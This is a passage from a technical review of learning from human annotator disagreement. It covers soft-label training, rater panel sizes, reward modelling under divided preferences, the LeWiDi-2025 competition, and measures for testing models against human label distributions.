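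Glockner and colleagues then trained DeBERTa, a language model with a few hundred million parameters, to judge a claim from a passage. They trained one version on a single label per passage and another on the distribution of the raters' labels. A third version applied temperature scaling to the single-label model, using the temperature that brought its predictions closest to the raters' distributions on separate items. They evaluated the models with the measures Baan and colleagues proposed for calibration to people.

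| | Distribution error | Ranking score | Average entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average distribution for every item | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Trained on single labels | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Single labels, then temperature scaling | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Trained on distributions | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling closed about 30% of the gap in distribution error between the two kinds of training. It closed about half in a system that first picked out the evidence sentences and then judged the claim from those alone. A developer with an existing single-label model can therefore get a useful part of the benefit, though not most of it, without retraining.

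Leaving the disputed items out of training gave worse results on those items. A model trained only on the items without uncertainty marks had a distribution error of 0.36 on the uncertain items, against 0.25 for a model trained on everything. It did slightly better on the clear items (0.07 against 0.10). The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the full training set was about twice as large, but it is still relevant because many projects discard low-agreement items on the expectation that these items will do harm.

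Measuring only accuracy would have hidden much of this. The single-label model matched the inferred label 94% of the time on the clearer subset and 69% of the time on the uncertain subset, where its answer agreed with only 57% of the individual verdicts. Even the model trained on distributions did poorly on rare verdicts. When at least one rater had chosen "refutes", the probability it gave that verdict was off by 0.19 on average.

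### Results on other tasks

Singh and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on three datasets. They used large pretrained models to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, kept those models fixed, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. A lower KL divergence means a closer match with the raters.

| Dataset | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Accuracy, hard and soft |
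|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult photographs from CIFAR-10H | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5%, 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8%, 55.3% |
| Politeness of messages | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0%, 52.0% |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that figure is for the photographs alone, and the average across the three datasets is about 20%. Soft labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any dataset, and they improved it on ChaosNLI. The hard-label models also began to overfit earlier, improving on the training items while getting worse on others.

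These results leave open a cheaper explanation. Perhaps a model benefits from any target that is less extreme than 100%, in which case nobody needs to pay for extra raters. Label smoothing is a standard way to produce such targets. It takes the fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the majority's answer and spreads it evenly over all $K$ answers:

$$t_c = (1-\alpha)\,[c = \text{majority answer}] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

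With three answers and $\alpha = 0.3$, the target is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for every item, whether the raters were unanimous or evenly split. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared five strengths of smoothing with real soft labels on ChaosNLI, using a smaller version of DeBERTa. Besides KL divergence, Kohli measured the entropy correlation, the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the raters' verdicts. It is high if the model's probabilities are most spread out on the items that people dispute most.

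| Training | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.226 | 0.487 | 76.9% |
| Majority labels, then temperature scaling | 0.212 | 0.491 | 76.9% |
| Label smoothing, best result at any strength | 0.175 | 0.489 | 77.5% |
| Soft labels from 100 raters | 0.136 | 0.643 | 77.8% |

Smoothing moved the model's KL divergence more than halfway to the soft-label result but did not improve its entropy correlation, because adding the same uncertainty to every target gives no information about which items are disputed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, smoothing gave a lower KL divergence than soft labels on the most disputed third of the items (0.143 against 0.167), but a divergence more than twice as high on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

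The comparison on KL divergence is somewhat biased towards soft labels, because the soft-label model was trained to minimise it. The entropy correlation is better evidence, since none of the models was trained to improve it. The soft-label model also kept its advantage when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the raters and tested against the other 20. Its correlation was 0.577, compared with at most 0.417 for the two smoothing strengths in that test.

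A broader comparison by Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, also favoured this approach. They tried 14 training methods on six datasets and scored them with six measures. Training on soft labels or on the separate verdicts did best overall, and even beat methods that directly optimised some of the researchers' own new measures. These two methods were the simplest, and they did similarly well because they minimise nearly the same loss. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), the same four researchers found that such methods also made models fairer than majority labels did, though only in some configurations.

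The evidence that soft labels help a model predict human disagreement is therefore fairly strong for small models. None of these experiments tested whether soft labels also help a model judge the truth of contested claims. Singh and colleagues' tasks were inference, politeness and photographs, Kohli's were inference and the safety of chatbot conversations, and AmbiFC's raters judged passages. Testing this would require training a model on people's credences about open factual claims, waiting until some of the claims were settled, and checking the model against both the raters and the outcomes. Until then, it is a guess that the results carry over to claims such as the one about coffee, although the improvement in predicting human verdicts probably does, because the loss is the same whatever the question.

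### How many raters are enough

Kohli also measured how the benefit of soft labels grows with the number of raters. For each panel size, Kohli drew that many raters at random from the hundred, trained a model on the distribution of their labels, and calculated what fraction it achieved of the improvement from majority labels to 100-rater soft labels.

| Raters per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
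|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten raters per item are enough to match the distribution, but 20 to 50 are needed to learn which items people dispute. KL divergence, which measures the match, depends mostly on the majority's share, and a few raters can estimate that well. Entropy, which measures how disputed an item is, also depends on the small shares, and a panel of five will often miss an answer that a tenth of people would give. The chatbot safety data showed the same pattern, with three raters giving 90% of the improvement on KL divergence and 62% on entropy.

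The numbers are probably a little optimistic, because Kohli always used the full 100 raters on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, which a project with ten raters per item couldn't do. But small panels can do better with a simple correction, which adds a third of a vote to each of the three answers before computing the shares, so that an answer nobody chose doesn't get exactly 0%. With this correction, ten raters matched the distribution almost as well as 100.

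Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between more claims and more raters per claim. Because the soft-label loss is an average over individual verdicts, training on even one randomly chosen rater per claim moves the model in the right direction on average. A developer who can find plenty of claims may therefore do better with few raters on each, provided the test claims have many raters.

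Kohli's figures also allow a rough comparison between such models and human raters. When Kohli computed entropy from only three raters' verdicts, it correlated at 0.44 with the entropy from all 100. With ten raters, the correlation was 0.74. The best soft-label models reached about 0.65 on items they had never seen. For finding disputed items in this dataset, these models were thus more useful than three raters but less useful than ten.

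### Predicting each rater separately

A soft label merges the raters before training starts. Some researchers instead keep them apart and predict each person's verdict. In a design that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in 2022, one shared network turns item $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and each rater $j$ has a small output layer of their own. For a true-or-false claim, this gives

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ says "true"} \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(w_j \cdot h(x) + b_j\bigr)$$

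Here $b_j$ is rater $j$'s general leaning towards "true", and $w_j$ describes how they respond to different features of a claim. For each claim, training uses only the verdicts of the people who rated it. To predict the vote share, the developer runs every rater's output layer and averages the results.

Predicting each rater's verdict helps when different people rated different claims. Suppose a project has six trusting raters and four sceptical ones, and only the sceptics rated a particular claim. One of the four called it true, so the soft label is 25%. If the model predicts from verdicts on other claims that five of the six trusting raters would probably accept it, its estimate for the whole panel is 60%.

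Predicting each rater's verdict separately can also partly distinguish doubt from disagreement, because the variance split works for the predicted probabilities too. But these probabilities are not the raters' own credences, and a value of 0.6 for one rater may only mean that the model has too little information about that person.

The developer can also decide afterwards whose predictions to include in the average, which is the basis of a method called jury learning.

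This method needs much more data about each person. Twenty ratings from one person are very little data for fitting $w_j$, and a new rater has no output layer at all. Developers can use descriptions of the rater instead, such as age or political party, but these help only on some tasks. The inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found in people's repeated answers also limits how well any model can predict those answers. The method suits projects with a few hundred committed raters, but it can't be used with a dataset that stores only vote counts.

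### What a reward model does with disagreement

Language models first learn from large amounts of text with the same cross-entropy loss. At each position, the label is the word the writer used, so each text counts like one rater's verdict. If 60% of writers called a claim true and the rest called it false in otherwise identical passages, a model that fitted those passages perfectly would give "true" a probability of 0.6.

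Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every response $a$ a single number $u(a)$, and trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The standard formula for fitting the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model:

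$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \sigma\bigl(u(a) - u(b)\bigr)$$

If 60% of people prefer response $a$ to response $b$, the loss is lowest when the reward for $a$ is $\mathrm{logit}(0.6) \approx 0.41$ higher than the reward for $b$. The difference in reward therefore reflects the vote share, provided the developer uses all the votes. If the developer used only the majority's choice, training would push the difference up without limit. The next stage largely discards the vote share, because a language model that maximises its reward gives response $a$ every time, whether the difference is 0.41 or 4. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

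The difference of 0.41 also can't show whether everyone slightly prefers $a$ or whether two camps have strong and opposite preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied this as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. Election theorists have studied the Borda count as a voting rule for centuries.

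Suppose a chatbot can tell users that coffee lengthens life, that it doesn't, or that the evidence is mixed. If 60% of people like "yes" best, 40% like "no" best, and everyone ranks "mixed" second, the average win rates against the other two answers are 60% for "yes", 50% for "mixed" and 40% for "no". The reward model ranks "yes" first, and the chatbot learns to give that answer to everyone. Now suppose 45% like "yes" best and 35% like "no" best, both groups still rank "mixed" second, and the remaining 20% like "mixed" best and are evenly divided on their second choice. "Mixed" then comes first with 60%, ahead of "yes" with 50% and "no" with 40%. Ranking by average win rate can therefore favour a compromise, but the evidence affects the ranking only by affecting which answers people like.

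A Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented values, that the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% who are well off and +10 to each of the other 20%. The average value is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$, so it is better to include the information. But the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of comparisons go against it. They also proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a person feels.

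Some raters may have no definite preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences to answers that people give without any underlying preference. In a 60/40 split, some of the 40% may have picked an answer only because the task required one.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of values for each response. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and its loss for a comparison in which someone preferred $a$ to $b$ is

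$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A single vote share can't determine both numbers, because a small difference in means with a small spread gives the same probability as a large difference with a large spread. The model has to learn the spread from many comparisons. A response that divides people will win a middling share of votes against good and bad alternatives alike, while the vote share of an uncontroversial response depends much more on its opponent. A second version predicts a histogram of values instead of a mean and a standard deviation.

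Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the instruction that applied to each comparison. To measure the effect of this omission, they calculated how much of the total variance in value came from differences between the responses' means. In the first version, the share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data shows that the model's output reflected the conflict between the instructions.

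They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The cautious versions based each score on the bottom 1% of the response's predicted distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
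|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses by its lower end, which penalises responses that do badly under either set of instructions. The experiment's conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different beliefs, and they tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them.

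Cautious scoring could reward evasive answers about contested claims, because it penalises any answer that a minority strongly dislikes. For example, some people strongly dislike being told that the Earth is round, so an evasive answer about its shape might get the highest reward. Caution makes much more sense when low scores reflect possible harm than when the people giving them are wrong about the facts.

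A model with one mean and one standard deviation also can't represent two camps, since a normal distribution has only one peak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this problem with a technique from image generation. During training, they add random noise to a known reward and teach a small network to predict the noise from the prompt and the response. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a reward is left. Repeating this many times gives a sample of rewards, which can form two or more clusters.

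Wang and colleagues compared the sampled rewards with repeated human ratings and report that the rewards formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed more. Language models trained on these rewards also improved. But the version trained on preference pairs learned from invented scores, which always placed the preferred response exactly 1 above the rejected one. If the dataset stored only the winner, a 51% preference and a unanimous one would get the same gap. The clusters would then have to come from patterns across similar responses, because the data would not record how people divided over any one of them.

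Other researchers start from individual annotators' votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from public datasets with several annotations per comparison, then uses those labels to train reward models that predict both a mean and a spread. Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank (2026), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, propose ways to build more preference datasets that preserve the variation between annotators.

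Training a language model with a better reward model can still push it towards a single answer. For ordinary RLHF, Wang and colleagues average their sampled rewards into one number, and the language model again learns to produce whatever scores highest. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that methods designed for diverse preferences can still end up with a single approved answer. One way around this for a contested claim is to ask the language model what share of people accept it and reward the model for being close to the measured share, so that the highest-scoring answer is the one that describes the disagreement correctly.

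## Testing AI systems against human distributions

If the answer key for a test is a distribution, the tester has to choose how to measure the distance between a model's probabilities and people's verdicts. Which of two models scores better can depend on the measure chosen.

### Measures of distance

Suppose people divide 60/40 on whether a claim is true. One model gives "true" a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.5. Only the 90/10 model clearly names the majority verdict, so it wins on accuracy. But it loses on KL divergence, the quantity that soft-label training minimises:

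$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31, \qquad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02$$

The 90/10 model does badly because it assigned a probability of only 0.1 to a verdict that 40% of people chose. If it had assigned that verdict 0, the divergence would be infinite.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, the same as the distribution error from the section on calibration. It is 0.3 for the 90/10 model and 0.1 for the 50/50 model. This measure is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of verdicts that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Some papers report the full sum, called the Manhattan distance, which is twice as large.

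Neither measure takes account of the order of the answers. Suppose 60% of people rate a claim 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 40% rate it 4. A model that puts the 40% at 3 instead has a total variation distance of 0.4, and so does a model that puts it at 1. The Wasserstein distance separates them. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. With $F_k$ and $G_k$ for the shares of people and of the model's probability at or below point $k$, it is

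$$W = \sum_k |F_k - G_k|$$

The result is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ for the model that was one point off and $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ for the one that was three points off.

All of these distances compare one claim at a time, so they do not show directly whether a model is most uncertain about the claims that people dispute most. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) therefore reports the entropy correlation, which Kohli also used, alongside KL divergence. But a model that always reverses people's verdicts, predicting 40/60 where they split 60/40, would still get a perfect correlation.

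| Measure | 90/10 model | 50/50 model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct | tie | whether the model picks the majority verdict |
| KL divergence | 0.31 | 0.02 | how little probability the model gave to verdicts that people chose |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.1 | the share of verdicts that differ |
| Wasserstein | 0.3 | 0.1 | how far the verdicts differ on an ordered scale |
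| Entropy correlation | needs many claims | needs many claims | whether the model can tell disputed claims from clear ones |

When there are only two possible answers, one step apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Total variation and the entropy correlation are useful together for contested claims, because a model can do well on one and fail on the other.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

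LeWiDi, short for "Learning with Disagreements", is a series of competitions for systems that predict human disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third edition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. It used four datasets:

- about 7,000 replies in conversations, which four to six people each rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6
- about 18,800 social media exchanges in nine languages, which an average of five people each labelled as ironic or not
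- 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrase each other
- 500 pairs of sentences from VariErr NLI, on which four people could each choose more than one label

Teams predicted the distribution of ratings for each item in one task and each rater's answer in the other. Lower scores are better throughout. The "most common" baseline gave every item the most frequent distribution or label from the training data.

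| Dataset and task | Measure | Random | Most common | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distribution | Wasserstein | 1.54 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Irony, distribution | Manhattan | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Paraphrase, distribution | Wasserstein | 3.35 | 3.23 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Inference, distribution | Manhattan | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
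| Sarcasm, each rater | error as share of scale | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Irony, each rater | share wrong | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase, each rater | error as share of scale | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Inference, each rater | share wrong | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks on average rank. Sorensen and Choi (2025, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*) started with a language model with 12 billion parameters and trained it first on more than 40 other datasets, most of which involve human variation, and then on each competition dataset. To predict one person's answer, they put as many of that person's earlier ratings as would fit into the prompt, usually between 15 and 35, and took the model's probability for each possible answer. They averaged these probabilities over the raters to get the distribution. All three teams in the table predicted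 individual answers first and derived the distribution from them.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on the raters' earlier ratings. When Sorensen and Choi gave it one example per rater instead of many, its distance on the paraphrase data rose from 1.20 to 2.27. Leaving out the raters' age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. On sarcasm, skipping the training on the competition's own data raised the distance from 0.75 to 0.96.

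The twinhter team used a much smaller model and clearly beat Opt-ICL at predicting individual raters' answers in the two datasets with only four raters. This may show that a small model can learn four people's habits well, but each of those test sets had only 50 items. Individual answers were evidently still hard to predict in the irony dataset, which had 506 raters. Even the winner got 29% of them wrong, against 32% for always giving the most common label.

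Every rater in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the scores don't measure how well the systems would do at the harder task of predicting new raters' judgments. None of the datasets included judgments about whether a claim about the world was true.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models ten of a rater's past answers and asked them to predict the next one, without any additional training. The models picked up some personal habits, such as one rater's preference for the score 0. But they often predicted unanimity for items that looked simple but had divided people. In one such item, somebody recalls when a person could live for a day on a few small Indian coins, and more than half of the raters called the reply, "How old are you?", ironic.

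### Whether language models can predict disagreement

Most developers do not have a rater's past answers, so it matters what a model can predict from the text alone. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of this, covering 60 combinations of model and prompt on five datasets. One dataset concerned hate speech, three concerned emotions in online posts, and one recorded which of two chatbot responses people found more helpful.

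One study compared two ways of getting a distribution from a model. The model either stated what percentage of raters would say yes or predicted the most likely answer ten times, with the frequencies of its answers used as the distribution. Stating the percentage came closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of 120 comparisons. Repeated predictions were better at identifying the majority label, which confirms that this is a different ability from predicting the distribution.

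Ni and colleagues also compared three ways of answering. Ordinary chat models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning step by step. The third used DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason through training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of "yes" answers on the most divided items when the prompt contained no examples.

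| | Chatbot preference | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Models trained on checkable answers | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Small model trained on human labels | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

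Ni and colleagues conclude that training models to reason on checkable answers significantly harms their predictions on items where people vary most. Models trained this way did better than the chat models in only 18% of all comparisons on these items. The averages above suggest a slightly narrower conclusion, because they were worse than chat models that reasoned step by step but better, on four of the five datasets, than chat models that answered directly. On ordinary items the results were mixed, and forcing the models to reason for longer rarely helped.

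A possible explanation comes from 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the written guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one, though 40 items are too few to establish it.

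The absolute errors are also large. Ni and colleagues selected the divided items so that the minority's share was always between a third and a half. Answering 50% every time would therefore never be more than 17 points off, and every language model's average error in the table is larger than that. Nobody could use this strategy in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which items divide people, but the comparison shows how often the models predicted agreement where people were divided.

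They also measured how well each model could find the disputed items in a random sample, by correlating predicted variance with actual variance. For chat models that reasoned step by step, the average correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. The better of two small models trained on thousands of human-labelled items reached 0.29 to 0.55 on four datasets but only 0.02 on chatbot preferences. Larger language models were better overall, but size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of disagreement.

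Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments that compares AI systems with people, measures the divergence between their answer distributions. On text, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a human reference and 0.28 for random answers. On images it scored 0.17, about halfway between the human reference and random answers. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar split, in which models capture the usual emotion label but not the uncertainty around it.

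Sampling a model repeatedly still reproduces human disagreement poorly. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models rated how likely a conclusion was, given some information. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating every time. Asking the models to play people with different personalities did not produce human levels of variation either. A model may well be able to predict that people will disagree and still give the same answer each time, so asking it directly how opinions divide is a fairer test.

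*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested models on court opinions and dissents and found, more encouragingly, that they were less certain on the questions where human raters agreed less. In most mismatches between a model and an individual rater, the model chose "hard to say" and the rater took a side. So models are not always overconfident about disputed questions. Overconfidence seems to depend on the subject and on whether the answer options include an explicit way to express doubt.

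Combining many models adds less variety than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label items from ChaosNLI. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. On one part of the dataset, all nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

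### The best score a model can get

Part of every measured error comes from the human side. The raters are a sample, so a model that knew exactly how the whole population divides would still not match them perfectly. If $h_c$ is the population's share for answer $c$ and $m$ people rate the item, the average squared distance between the sample and the population is

$$\frac{1 - \sum_c h_c^2}{m}$$

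For a claim that divides the population 60/40, this is $0.48/m$. The table shows the average score of a perfect model on such a claim.

| Raters | Squared distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

This makes the irony results look better. Opt-ICL's Manhattan distance of 0.42 is a total variation distance of 0.21, and most items had about five raters. With five raters, even a perfect system would have a distance of 0.17 on average on a 60/40 item. Its distance would be smaller on items with less disagreement, so the gap between Opt-ICL and a perfect system is hard to work out, but it is certainly smaller than 0.21. The correlations Ni and colleagues reported also have a ceiling, because a few raters' verdicts are only a rough guide to how disputed an item is, as the section on training showed.

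With few raters, a wrong prediction can also score better than the correct one, as the section on calibration showed for a single rater. With three raters on the 60/40 claim, a model that predicts 67/33 gets an average total variation distance of 0.21, lower than the 0.23 for the correct 60/40. This happens because three people can only split 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3, and 67/33 exactly matches 2–1, the most common split. The Manhattan and Wasserstein distances have the same problem, but the average squared distance or KL divergence is always lowest when the model predicts the population's true shares. The problem may be one reason Sorensen and Choi got better results on sarcasm and inference by mixing the model's single best guesses into its probabilities.

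The noise in squared distance is also easy to subtract. To estimate it for each item, we replace $h_c$ with the observed shares and divide by $m-1$ instead of $m$. A 3–2 split gives $0.48/4 = 0.12$, and a unanimous panel gives 0. We then average these values over all items and subtract the result from the model's average squared distance. The difference estimates the model's average squared distance from the population. This estimate is unreliable for a single item but good for a large test set, provided the raters are a random sample of the population.

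The same formula can convert a model's error into an equivalent number of people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models each choose one label per item in ChaosNLI and compared the panel's vote shares with the 100 human verdicts on each item. On one part of the dataset, the panel's squared distance from the human distribution was 0.197, while a single random person's would have been about 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by 0.197 gives 2.3, so the 32 models matched the human distribution about as well as two or three randomly chosen people. The panel was equivalent to 3.4 and 3.8 people on the other two parts, and to only 1.5 on a set of possibly toxic comments. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise the ChaosNLI figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

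That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because each gave a single label rather than an estimate of how people divide. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that the models would do better if they stated percentages.

Some researchers estimate the ceiling by splitting the human raters into groups and comparing them. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, a 2025 study of attitudes to migrants, did this for detailed labels of political speeches. The average total variation distance was 0.45 between human groups, 0.57 between GPT-5 and the humans, and 0.49 between a group of models and the humans. A randomised baseline scored 0.75. The group of models' distance was close to the one between human groups, though it would look poor without that comparison.

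But a model can score better than 0.45. When we compare two halves of a panel, both contain sampling noise, and each has only half the raters, so the average squared distance between them is four times that between the full panel and a perfect model. A model that scores slightly worse than "human against human" can therefore have much room to improve. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that more elaborate estimates of the ceiling also vary substantially with the method, and recommends reporting a range when the methods conflict.

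### How many raters a test needs

A tester with money for 1,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 1,000 items or 20 people about each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulation to compare such plans in *Forest vs Tree*, a study by the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google. They fitted a model of human disagreement to several real datasets, then generated artificial items. For each item, they drew ratings from humans and two AI systems, all simulated. System A's ratings came from the same distribution as the human ratings, while system B's came from that distribution mixed with random noise. A good test should show that system A is better.

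They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. For the case where B was 30% noise, the table shows the smallest total that separated the systems at the 5% significance level, and the number of raters per item that separated them most clearly at that total.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
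| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive comments, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Adding raters helps when the measure uses the whole distribution of ratings, but adding items helps more when the measure is accuracy against the majority label. Korn and Welty concluded in their 2026 summary for Google, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that testers often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

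This advice is sound in direction, but the table's extreme numbers would not suit a real test. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, which is enough in the simulation because B's noise affects every comment. A real system might handle insults well but fail on sarcasm, and a test of eight comments could easily miss that. The simulated systems also gave as many separate answers as there were human raters, which added sampling noise. A system that states its probabilities directly avoids that noise, so testing it might take fewer human ratings. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model such systems or check the results by collecting new data. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, the best number of raters per item for total variation on these three datasets fell to between five and seven.

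The simulation also treated every rating as coming from a new person. One person usually rates many items, and an unusually strict rater affects all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real raters together with their rating habits. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare two systems rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure close to total variation. A tester who ignores repeated raters will be too sure that one system is better. Having more people rate fewer items each reduces the problem.

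Testing whether an AI system can replace a human rater requires fewer raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test for this purpose, recommends three raters and at least 100 items because its results on six datasets barely changed between panels of three and ten people. Other purposes still need larger panels, but deciding whether a model is an acceptable substitute for one person does not require an accurate distribution for each item.

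### Grading an assistant's answer about a contested claim

A chatbot asked whether coffee lengthens life answers in sentences, so a tester has to decide what a good answer would contain. The tester could grade the answer for accuracy, for how well it matches public opinion, or for how correctly it describes the disagreement. The survey that Wagner and Abend cite, in which 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure, shows how far these grades can differ.

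| Answer about the Earth's shape | Accuracy | Match with public opinion | Description of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is round" every time | correct | 20 points off | none |
| "Round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10%, "unsure" 10% | wrong for one user in ten | perfect | none |
| "People disagree about it" | no false statement | can't be scored | true but misleading |
| "It is round, though about 10% of American adults in a 2022 survey thought it was flat" | correct | can't be scored | correct |

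TruthfulQA, a well-known test of accuracy that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Each response is compared with fixed lists of true and false answers. Its creators estimated that people would disagree with these reference answers on 2% to 6% of the questions, or roughly 16 to 49 of them. Disagreement at that rate matters little when one model scores 60% and another 80%, but it could account for the entire difference between scores of 95% and 97%.

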